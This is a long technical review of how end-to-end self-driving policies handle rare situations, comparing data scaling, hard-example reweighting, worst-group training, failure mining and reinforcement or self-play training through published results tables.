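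The studies by Waymo, NVIDIA, and Zheng and colleagues report no overall decline as the dataset or the computation grows. None of them shows how closed-loop driving in long-tail situations changes as more ordinary driving is recorded. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who scored two targeted types of situation on recordings, and from Waymo, which simulated unusually interesting scenarios but did not break down the results by type.

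### Which differences could explain the 2019 result?

| Study | Training data | Error on recordings | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 experiment | 2 to 100 hours in one simulated town | Not the main test | Best with 10 hours in most tests |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours in more than 10 countries | Fell throughout | Levelled off at 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to about 30,000 hours in various cities | Fell throughout | Some scores kept rising, while safety and comfort slowed |
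| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours, with varying computation | Fell with computation | Failures fell with computation |
| Jeon and colleagues | Up to 200 hours of short, varied scenes | Fell | Success peaked at 20,000 scenes |

The 2019 result conflicts with the later ones less than it appears to, because the smoothest curves in the larger studies measure errors on recorded drives, while the 2019 decline appeared when the model was driving the car. An open-loop test, which uses only recordings, would also have missed the plateau in NVIDIA's policies.

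The variety of places is the most plausible reason why more hours helped elsewhere. NVIDIA's test regions did not overlap with its training regions, so the falling error shows that what the policy learned carried over to new places. In 2019, by contrast, all the training data came from the same 2.9 km of road. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by fitting separate curves to driving from four cities. Clips from Boston and Singapore gave the largest early gains, and clips from Pittsburgh kept helping for longer. Clips from Las Vegas helped least and soon stopped adding much. The value of an hour of driving therefore depends on the city and on what the dataset already contains.

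Dimlioglu and colleagues also used these curves to filter clips, and got a higher score from 1,000 additional clips selected this way than from 4,000 chosen at random (81.7 against 80.4). In a second dataset, 2,400 selected clips did as well as all 4,141. The remaining clips were therefore redundant but apparently harmless, which supports the idea that repetitive driving adds little, but not that it makes a policy worse. Filtering can't fully explain why the 2019 findings differ from later ones, because Codevilla and colleagues had filtered their recordings too.

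Model size does not explain the decline well. NVIDIA's smaller policy used an 18-layer image network, and Zheng and colleagues used a 34-layer one, the same depth as in 2019. Both policies kept improving on recordings. Larger networks made better use of NVIDIA's data, but the 7-billion-weight policy got worse after training on nuPlan, which shows that even a large policy can get worse when the added data have the wrong mix.

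The studies gave their models different inputs, which could matter for the inertia problem. Naumann and colleagues left out the car's past path because it reveals too much about the future, but their policies still received the current speed and acceleration. Waymo's models received five seconds of history and still failed less often with more computation. The speed shortcut was therefore available in the later studies too, and none of them tested for it with false speed readings. Waymo's models also had no images to interpret, which should make the real reasons for an action easier to learn.

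The 2019 policy output a single action and trained on absolute error, while Waymo's models output probabilities and trained on the log loss. Li and colleagues compared similar choices on two datasets. With about 100,000 frames, a planner that output a single path and trained on absolute error did best, and one that predicted a sequence of discrete actions with the log loss did worst. With 70 million frames, the order reversed. Holtz and colleagues found a similar pattern in closed-loop driving, where diffusion planners gained more from extra data than single-path planners did. A single-path policy may therefore stop benefiting from extra data sooner, but neither comparison shows that its driving gets worse.

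Repetition in training differed as well. NVIDIA went through the 16-hour dataset 20 times and the 8,192-hour dataset twice, while the 2019 policies were trained until the error on held-out driving kept rising. Repetition isn't always a problem. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that repeated recordings were about as useful as new ones for a model that predicts video, possibly because its training adds different noise each time. A policy trained to copy the same action from the same image doesn't get that variation.

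Chance is harder to rule out. Codevilla and colleagues used four random seeds for their main curves, and Jeon and colleagues used three. Waymo's 84 runs used models of different sizes rather than repeats of one model, but fitting a curve through many runs also reduces the influence of a lucky one. Neither Naumann and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report a spread across seeds for their main results. This matters little when error falls steadily as the dataset grows several hundredfold, but it matters more for closed-loop driving, where the seed effects seen in 2019 were large enough to create or hide a decline between two neighbouring dataset sizes.

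## What happens when training favours the hard cases?

Rare situations count for little in the average because every recorded pair has the same weight. A developer can reweight the existing data by drawing hard examples more often during training or by scaling up their loss. Wen and colleagues did this for the frames where a driver's behaviour changes, but it works for any difficult driving a developer can identify.

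Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo tested the idea on more than 14,000 hours of recordings, cut into over five million ten-second segments. They trained a policy on a tenth of the data, favouring hard segments, and it collided less often than one trained on all the data. When they favoured hard segments too strongly, the policy got worse at easy driving.

### Teaching a network to recognise difficulty

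Driving logs don't come with difficulty labels, so Bronstein and colleagues used results from Waymo's routine testing. In these tests, new versions of the driving software take over recorded segments in simulation, and engineers look for collisions and near misses. The researchers used the results to train a difficulty model, a network that predicts from a recorded segment whether driving software would have a collision or near miss there.

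The difficulty model takes two overhead pictures of each segment. One shows the path of the recording car, and the other shows the road and the movements of other road users. An image network compresses the pictures into lists of numbers, and a smaller network turns these into a score between 0 and 1. The smaller network was trained on 5,600 segments with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without. Collisions and near misses make up a much smaller share of the full log, so only the order of the scores matters, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a collision.

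The researchers then sorted the training segments by score into ten buckets of equal size, with average scores from 0.013 in the easiest to 0.573 in the hardest. They compared three ways of drawing examples from the buckets, each using a tenth of the available data:

- The simplest scheme uses only the hardest bucket.
- An even spread over the scores draws from each bucket in proportion to the range of scores it covers. The hardest bucket runs from 0.41 to 0.94, so it supplies about 57% of the examples, and the easiest supplies about 2%.
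- A gradual shift starts with equal weights and moves towards the hard buckets. At training step t, a bucket with average score s has the weight (1 − s) × 0.999975^t + s. After 200,000 steps, the hardest bucket supplies about 35% of the examples and the easiest about 1%.

The policy learned through both behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation. In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving, and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The policy drives in simulation while it learns, so it also practises in situations that its own mistakes lead to. The benefit of reweighting might be smaller or larger with behaviour cloning alone.

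### Fewer collisions from a tenth of the data

Bronstein and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds and tested it in simulation on 20,000 segments drawn at random from a different period. All the figures are percentages. Progress is how far the policy drove along the route compared with the recorded driver.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Left the road | Any of these failures | Progress |
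|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Even spread over scores | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| Gradual shift | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

The gradual shift lowered collisions by about 14% compared with training on everything. That difference is roughly twice its standard error, and the difference in overall failures is slightly less than twice its own. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

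Training on all the data instead of a random tenth added about 12,600 hours of the same mix, but made the policy neither measurably better nor measurably worse. Both policies trained for the same number of steps, so the one with all the data saw each segment a tenth as often. Longer training might have produced a difference between them.

The policy trained on the hardest tenth had far fewer collisions in the hardest segments than the policy trained on a random tenth, but it was more likely to leave the route or the road in easy ones. It also made less progress overall. Training on only the hardest 1% led to failure in 3.66% of segments, more than with no selection.

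Some easy driving is evidently worth keeping. When the researchers trained a policy on the hardest and easiest tenths together, its failure rate was 2.94%, almost the same as with the gradual shift, although this policy used twice as much data. *CoopDistill* (2026) uses a similar gradual shift to train cars to coordinate with each other. It mixes difficult scenes with fresh ones and raises the share of difficult scenes as training goes on.

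### Choosing the weights

With weights, the imitation loss becomes

L_w = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th pair and ℓᵢ its error. Drawing a pair three times as often has the same effect on average as tripling its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights matters in practice, because otherwise large weights would also make the training steps larger. Sudhakar and colleagues rescale their weights for this reason. They give ordinary driving a weight of 1 and raise it to at most 15 where the recorded driver brakes, pulls away or otherwise changes speed markedly.

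Reweighting alone lowered the policy's average error over three seconds from 0.274 to 0.264 metres in scenes with a traffic light or stop line. The extra predictions about the light and the line helped more, lowering it to 0.255 on their own, and the two methods together lowered it to 0.247. Reweighting may not have caused the rise in needless stops at green lights, since the extra predictions alone raised these to 4.0%, slightly more than the two methods together did.

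One way to choose a weight for rare cases is to estimate how much more harm an error does in a rare case than in a common one. When 0.03% of cases are rare, training favours policy B over policy A if the weight is above about 44.

Weights can't add events that the log doesn't contain. A common measure of what a weighted dataset is worth is its effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Take a million pairs, 300 of them rare. If the rare pairs have a weight of 100, the effective size is about 265,000. If they have a weight of 3,332, enough to make up half of the total, it is only about 1,200. Training then depends heavily on perhaps half a dozen events, including anything odd about them.

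Importance weights can also undo a change in sampling. If a bucket's natural share is p and training draws from it with probability q, multiplying its loss by p/q restores the original average. Bronstein and colleagues tried this with a scheme that updated the sampling every 1,000 steps and favoured buckets where the policy's loss was high. When the scheme favoured them strongly, it soon drew at least 75% of its examples from the hardest bucket.

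Without correction, this policy collided in 1.06% of segments, the lowest rate in the study. With full correction, it collided in 1.99%, more than after training on a random tenth. The correction removes the priority that sampling gave to hard cases and makes training noisier. The hardest bucket, with a natural share of 10%, gets a weight of about 0.13, while a bucket drawn 1% of the time gets a weight of 10. The researchers tested more than twenty versions, so the lowest rate is probably partly due to luck.

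### Training for the worst group

A developer can also stop averaging over groups of situations and minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) developed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each group g has a weight, which training repeatedly multiplies by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's average loss and η is a small positive number. Training then rescales the weights to sum to 1, so groups with high losses gain influence. This method prefers policy B to policy A however rare the rare cases are, because B's worst group has an error of 0.5 and A's has 2.0.

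A group can also have a high loss because its drivers behave unpredictably. Suppose drivers at one roundabout vary so much that no policy can get the loss there below 0.6. Once the loss in every other group is below 0.6, the roundabout remains the worst group, and training concentrates on it without any benefit. Developers could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, but they seldom know that number.

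Bronstein and colleagues tried a related method that moves weight towards buckets with high losses, and its results depended heavily on the settings. One version had the lowest overall failure rate in the study, 2.83%, while another failed in 5.14% of segments.

A third option is to discard common examples until every group is the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* that balancing groups by discarding or reweighting examples matched more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. For driving, the groups would have to be broad, because discarding common pairs from a million-pair log to match 300 rare ones would leave 600 pairs, far too few to learn to drive from.

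### When the weights stop mattering

Weighting changes a policy's best answer only when the policy must give the same answer in situations that call for different ones. In the earlier example, the policy had to give one braking value for 99 moments without braking and one with braking at 6 m/s². Giving the braking moment a weight of 99 raises the best value under squared error from 0.06 to 3 m/s², so the car now brakes firmly on an empty road. If the policy can tell the two situations apart, its best values are 0 and 6 m/s² at any weight.

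A network large enough to fit every training example perfectly can bring every ℓᵢ to zero, and the weighted loss is then zero whatever the weights are. The weights could still affect how the network behaves in new situations, by steering training towards one perfect fit instead of another. For linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero, however, the weights don't affect which perfect fit training reaches. Each step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to the model's coefficients. The weights change the sizes of those multiples, but only one perfect fit can result from such additions, the minimum-norm solution.

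Deep networks seem to behave similarly. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influenced networks early in training but had less effect later. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored some of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, but dropout did not. Group DRO likewise needed a strong L2 penalty or early stopping to work well in large networks. Both can keep the network from fitting every training example, so the importance weights can still affect which errors remain.

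Discarding examples doesn't have this weakness, because the network no longer has to fit them. This may be why training a large network on a balanced 3.4% of the celebrity photographs worked better than weighting the full set.

Policies trained on thousands of hours of driving are unlikely to match every recorded action, because drivers act differently in nearly identical situations. Reweighting should therefore keep much of its effect on large driving logs. It is more likely to fail when a developer repeats a few hundred rare clips many times, since the network can memorise them and learn little about similar situations.

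### Letting the policy find its own hard cases

A recorded log may also lack the situations that a particular policy handles badly, such as those its own mistakes lead to. DAgger adds these to the training data, with the expert's corrections. When Prakash and colleagues applied it in CARLA, the policy's success rate began to fall after the second round of added data, even in the training town. Like Codevilla and colleagues in 2019, they think the amount of ordinary driving grew faster than the variety of the data. But each round also continued training the previous round's policy, so longer training could have contributed to the decline.

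Their remedy is to keep only the most useful moments, which they call critical states. They started with a policy trained on 10 hours of expert driving and let it drive for about 15 hours per round. In the first round, they kept about 2 hours of that driving. They kept the dataset at 10 hours by randomly removing some of the original expert driving, and stopped when a round produced less than half an hour of critical states.

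The choice of which moments to keep had a large effect. One version kept those when the policy was most uncertain, measured by how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. Prakash, Behl and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* that this produced an overcautious driver that braked too much and often ran out of time. The version that generalised best to new conditions kept the moments when the policy's braking differed most from the expert's.

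In dense traffic in Town 2, a policy trained with critical states completed 91 of 250 trips across ten unfamiliar kinds of weather, compared with 64 for an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy. But in the two kinds of weather that NoCrash uses, it completed 8 of 50 trips and the ordinary policy completed 16, so a developer who tested only those two would have concluded that the method failed.

### Common actions in critical situations

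Reweighting examples by how common an action is can give too much weight to the wrong ones. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* describes a CARLA policy that chooses a target speed from eight options. The original training recipe gave more common speeds lower weights, with 0.29 for a target of zero and 4.76 for 16 m/s. Removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 out of 100, averaged over three seeds.

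A target speed of zero is common because cars spend a lot of time waiting at red lights, but it is also the right target when a pedestrian steps out, so those frames got the low weight too. The inertia problem is a reason to give less weight to frames where the car is standing still, but a weight based on target speed alone can't do that and also give more weight to frames where the car must stop for a pedestrian.

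The researchers had more success with filtering. They kept every frame where the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction of the planned path changed by more than half a degree, along with a random 14% of the others. This filter keeps the moment a car begins to stop for a pedestrian but drops most of the wait at a red light. It left 51% of the dataset, so they doubled the number of passes through the data to keep the amount of training similar. The policy's score on secret test routes rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6.

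### Hard examples that teach nothing

High loss or uncertainty can mean a policy has something to learn, but it can also mean nobody could have predicted the driver's action. In the same CARLA study, the programmed expert originally braked for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked vehicles. A policy using cameras can't see the reason for the braking, so it has trouble predicting it and learns little from those frames. When the researchers made the expert brake later and more sharply, in front of a visible pedestrian, policies trained on its driving hit pedestrians about a quarter as often. Selecting the highest-loss frames from the original dataset would probably have produced a training set full of unexplained braking.

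Dimlioglu and colleagues found that selecting training clips for uncertainty can be worse than selecting them at random. Their starting policy, trained on 1,000 clips, scored 72.0 on a measure of safe and lawful planning. They then added 4,000 more clips.

| How they chose the 4,000 clips | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| For variety | 83.6 |
| By each city's expected benefit | 84.3 |

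Uncertainty here means that the policy spread its probability over many paths. It may do so because the situation is new to it or because several paths are equally good. More examples would obviously help only in the first case.

In another experiment, on a smaller dataset, they chose the clips where the policy planned worst. This worked about as well as their full method up to 800 added clips. Beyond that it did worse, but still beat random choice. Low planning scores are a more direct sign of failure than uncertainty is, but choosing clips by these scores alone may make the dataset too narrow.

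Mislabelled examples are a more extreme form of the problem. Boosting, a classic machine-learning method, trains repeatedly and gives more weight to whatever the model still gets wrong. Suppose one pair in a dataset of 100,000 has the wrong label, and each round doubles the weight of every remaining mistake. If the model keeps getting that pair wrong and the other pairs each keep a weight of 1, after 17 rounds the mislabelled pair has a weight of 131,072, more than all the others combined.

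### Mining failures that recur

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tries to avoid this by looking for failures that recur. Its leaders Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road. If the system fails whenever it meets this scene, the failure hardly affects the average loss, but it is a serious and repeatable danger. They propose to minimise the average loss within the worst scenario:

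minimise over θ: max over s of E[ ℓ ], averaged over variations of scenario s

A mislabelled image can have a very large loss, but other images of the same scenario should not share the error, so it has little effect on the scenario's average.

In this version of group DRO, an AI agent called Meteor proposes the groups during training. Meteor examines a failure and suggests a cause, for instance that the system overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes, with queries such as "Torso visible, no legs". If the system does significantly worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. If the recordings contain too few examples, a generative model makes more.

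Xu and colleagues at Waymo sorted their logs into 11 fixed categories, whereas Meteor can identify a weakness that no one thought to list. However, it could miss failures that have no simple description. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not report how much Meteor has improved their company's systems.

They do offer a theory of why ordinary training learns rare cases so slowly. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider a common situation with two equally good actions. Each recorded choice pushes the network's weights in one direction or the other at random, and over T training steps these pushes build up in proportion to √T. A rare situation with one right answer always pushes the same way, so its effect grows with pT, where p is its probability. In their model, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

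p × √(T × d)

where d is the number of inputs. To keep this ratio at a useful level, T must be at least about 1/(d × p²), so a situation that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. By the same formula, drawing a rare situation ten times as often reduces the number of steps a hundredfold, as long as it is still rare after the change.

The proof covers a small network and an artificial dataset in which 90% of examples have a label chosen by coin toss, so real policies may behave differently. Under the theory, error can also fall as slowly as T^−0.1, the rate that Mobileye takes from language models. At that rate, cutting the error to a hundredth of its current value would take 10²⁰ times as much data. Even at the faster rate that Zheng and colleagues measured for displacement error, the same cut would take about 40 billion times as much.

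Others combine several selection methods. *AXE* (2026), a report on a driving challenge entry, describes a set of 1,400 clips chosen partly because they showed rare manoeuvres and partly because they resembled scenes where an earlier policy had failed. Those failures included fast driving on straight roads, which few people would have labelled hard.

### Useful to one policy, harmful to another

Even a correct difficulty score may not reveal which examples will improve a policy. In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of 208,413 simulated driving examples by calculating how a little extra training on each would change a policy's errors in separate test scenes. To check the estimates, they sorted the examples into five groups by value, removed one group at a time and retrained. Removing either of the two lowest groups raised the policy's score, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, so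 some of the data was harmful, not just redundant. Removing the highest group lowered the score by 1.3 points.

The policy scored 88.3 when trained with the most valuable quarter of the simulated examples, 85.7 with a random quarter, 85.5 with all of them and 84.8 with real driving alone. Compared with training on real driving alone, scores fell in 11.6% of scenes with the selected quarter and in 32.2% with all the simulated examples.

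The method raises an example's value if it reduces imitation error in scenes where the policy already drives well, and lowers it if it reduces error in scenes where the policy drives badly. According to the paper, this rewards examples that resemble the policy's stronger behaviour. The method's success suggests that closer imitation in difficult scenes doesn't always lead to better driving, at least when the examples come from a simulator.

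The values also barely agreed between three types of policy. Of the examples in either of two policies' top quarters, about 15% were in both, and chance would give 14%. This seems to conflict with Waymo's finding that a difficulty score learned from other driving software helped a new policy. Both results could be right, since different policies may struggle at the same junction but need different examples to improve. Some of the disagreement between policies may also come from errors in the estimates, which Xu, Guo and colleagues checked by removing groups for only one of the three policies.

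### Checking for excessive caution

A policy trained mostly on dangerous moments may learn to drive as if every situation were dangerous. In the main Waymo test, the policy trained with an even spread over difficulty scores made almost as much progress as one trained on a random tenth of the data. But the other road users in that test replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Bronstein and colleagues ran a second test in busier scenes where learned drivers controlled some of the other vehicles. The even-spread policy failed in 2.13% of segments, compared with 3.05% for the random-tenth policy, but it covered only 75.5% of the recorded driver's distance, compared with 84.6%. The researchers don't know why, but the even-spread policy may have learned to give way too readily to cars that would have made room for it.

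Collision rates alone would not show whether a policy has become too cautious. A better test pairs each dangerous scene with a harmless version, so that a policy that simply brakes more does well on the first and badly on the second. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses such pairs. In that study, researchers added 1,121 generated dangerous scenarios to a policy's original training data and retrained it. They then tested it on the unedited versions of 559 recorded scenes that they had also edited to make dangerous. It covered less ground than a policy retrained on the original data alone, but the difference was only about 1% of the recorded driver's distance, and it did not brake hard more often.

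## Can a car learn rare situations from consequences instead of examples?

Reweighting makes the few recorded examples of a rare situation count for more, but the policy still has only those examples to copy. Reinforcement learning needs no recorded driver. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and gains reward for good results such as progress and loses it for bad ones such as collisions. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

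J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. E is an average over the drives that the policy's own actions produce, not over recorded pairs.

The penalty for hitting a fallen ladder can be as large as the penalty for hitting a car in a queue, however rarely ladders appear in the logs. The developer can also make rare events more common in simulation. The carmaker Xiaomi did this for *DriveZero*, because cars ahead rarely braked suddenly in its logs. At the start of a run, the simulator chooses each vehicle ahead with a probability of 3%. Every 0.2 seconds, each chosen vehicle has a 5% chance of starting an emergency stop. Over a 22-second run, a chosen vehicle is almost certain to brake (1 − 0.95¹¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%), so about 3% of the vehicles ahead make an emergency stop.

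Learning from consequences should also help with the inertia problem, because a car that stays stopped at a green light gets no further reward for progress.

Most of the systems described here are trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy takes slightly random actions, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward should follow from each situation. An action's advantage is how much the reward that followed it exceeded the critic's estimate. PPO adjusts the policy in small steps, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

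### Imitation with a penalty for danger

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of learning at Waymo. Their objective is

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ × E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

where s is a situation, a is an action and R is the reward. The first term depends on how the policy drives in simulation. The second is behaviour cloning with the log loss, averaged over the recorded pairs D, and λ sets how much it counts. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but where there are few recordings it has to rely mainly on the reward.

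The reward covers only safety. Its collision term is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. This is 0 when that vehicle is at least a metre away and −1 on contact. The road term is 0 when the car is at least a metre inside the road edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 a metre or more beyond it. The policy has to learn progress, traffic rules and smooth driving from the human examples.

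The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policies received the positions of other vehicles, the road layout, the traffic lights and the route. Lu and colleagues grouped the test segments by collision risk, using the difficulty model from Bronstein and colleagues' study. For policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data, the table shows the percentage of segments in which the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

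| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Combined | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

In the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. But adversarial imitation did slightly better over all segments, so the combined policy probably does worse in easy driving. Its failure rate in the easier half is roughly 3.9%, against 2.7% for adversarial imitation, though this estimate assumes that all the groups came from the same recordings, which they didn't. The combined policy also did worse overall when both methods trained on all the data (3.35% against 2.48%),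 so training on hard segments doesn't fully explain its worse overall result.

Part of the gap may come from the simulator, where other road users replay their recorded movements. A replayed car can't brake for a policy that drives more slowly than the human did. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy in the harder groups. Another road user hit the car because it had departed from the recorded drive in 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of adversarial imitation's. The combined policy clipped objects beside it in 8 failures, compared with 16 for adversarial imitation, and left the road in 2, compared with 8.

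Reinforcement learning alone produced a car that swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance the human drove. In one example, it slowed in a junction and another car hit it from behind. Adding a small reward for progress to the combined method made the car drive much farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

In the earlier *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020), Cao, Bıyık and colleagues used imitation to learn separate driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between them. People can easily demonstrate a style, but demonstrating when to switch is less natural. In simulated near-accidents, the combination was safer and more efficient than any single style.

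### Practising among copies of the same policy

Apple's GIGAFLOW uses no human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it through self-play, in which one network controls every road user. Up to 150 road users share a map, and each tries to reach its own destination.

The policy receives data on nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights instead of camera images. It also receives the size, position, direction and speed of nearby road users, but not their destinations. It is rewarded for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and penalized for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

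Each road user has its own random weights for these rewards, and the policy receives those weights as an input. The same network can therefore drive one car cautiously and another through red lights, and a few cars drive against the traffic. Since the policy can't observe the other cars' weights, it has to learn to cope with drivers who may behave unexpectedly.

One GIGAFLOW training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Waymo's 447,000 hours of recordings amount to about 51 years. The training used eight maps with 136 km of road in total, which the simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored for variety. In one test, obstacles forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the farthest lane still sometimes failed after 10 billion training steps, but succeeded reliably after 100 billion.

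Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier result in all three. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault, though an outside reviewer might be stricter.

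In a long self-play test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, or more than 3 million km. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the other drivers in the test were copies of the policy, set to prioritize safety, so we can infer little from the result about driving among people.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open reproduction of GIGAFLOW with 3.8 million weights on December 3, 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). It trained for a trillion steps on CARLA maps and drives about 680,000 km between infractions in self-play. They caution that this figure comes from familiar maps and drivers, so it doesn't show how well the policy copes with new ones. On a set of long CARLA routes, the policy scored 90 out of 100, compared with 92 for GIGAFLOW and 81 for an imitation planner.

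Copying the general approach doesn't guarantee such results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's size on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. The policies scored 29 and 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93.

### A teacher that outscores recorded humans

*DriveZero* trains a "privileged" teacher policy, which receives exact information no real car has. Its input includes the positions of up to 95 other road users over the past 0.8 seconds, the map, the state of the traffic lights and two points on its route. Each training run starts from a recorded scene, but the teacher never copies the human driver's actions. The surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements in half of the runs and follow IDM, the car-following rule, in the other half.

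At each step without a crash, the reward is

r = g + (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆) / 110

where g is 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The six scores run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, staying centred, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Multiplying them stops good driving in one respect from making up for bad driving in another. If five are perfect and one is 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas their average would be 0.87. A run has 110 steps, so perfect scores add up to 1. A collision costs 1 and ends the run, so a crash halfway through also forfeits the remaining 0.5.

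The table shows closed-loop scores out of 100 on the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used. OpenGigaflow's scores come from Charraut and colleagues, and the rest come from *DriveZero*.

| Driver | Source of its behaviour | Traffic that reacts | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveZero's teacher | Reward | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reward | 93.8 | – |
| OpenGigaflow | Reward | 91.8 | 87.5 |
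| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Recorded humans | – | 80.3 | 93.5 |

The comparison with humans is fair only in replayed traffic, because a recorded human can't respond when the traffic reacts. There, the teacher scores 1.6 points higher than the humans here, 4.0 points higher on a set of hard scenarios (90.0 against 86.0) and 0.5 points higher on a random set.

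The teacher's lead over the humans may come partly from running red lights, which neither nuPlan's score nor the teacher's reward penalizes. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's researchers added a penalty for running them. The violation rate fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but scores in replayed traffic also fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, which is about as large as the teacher's lead.

### From exact positions to camera images

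A car on the road has to work from its sensors, but training a large camera-based network by trial and error takes too much computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning only for a small teacher that receives exact positions. The teacher's reward resembles GIGAFLOW's, with random weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other terms.

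A student policy then drives every car in a simulator that draws the world as simple boxes and lines. At each point, the teacher supplies the path it would take from there. This is DAgger with a learned expert, so the student practises recovering from its own mistakes. Finally, the researchers retrain only the network's image-processing part to handle real camera pictures.

On HUGSIM, the resulting policy averaged 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same planner trained on human paths. Almost all of the gain came from the medium level, where the score rose from 34.6 to 51.9. On the extreme level, which includes cars that deliberately steer into the policy's car, the score fell from 32.5 to 21.6. Drivers in self-play try to reach their own destinations, so the policy may have had little practice with cars that try to hit it.

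*DriveZero* also trains a camera-based student, but on recorded images paired with the paths its teacher would have taken. On NAVSIM, the student scored 93.9 when it learned from human paths and 93.6 when it learned from the teacher's. The score rose to 94.4 when the teacher also supplied paths to other destinations from the same starting points. The teacher's paths were no better for training than the human ones, but the teacher could supply paths that no human had driven.

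### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers can also start with a policy that already imitates people and improve it with rewards. NVIDIA trains its Alpamayo models with imitation first and then reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* includes results for PlannerRFT, a diffusion planner trained in the same order. On the hard nuPlan scenarios with reacting traffic, PlannerRFT scored 72.2, compared with 69.2 for Diffusion Planner, which learns only by imitation. DriveZero's teacher scored 89.2 on the same scenarios without imitating anyone, though the systems differ in many other ways.

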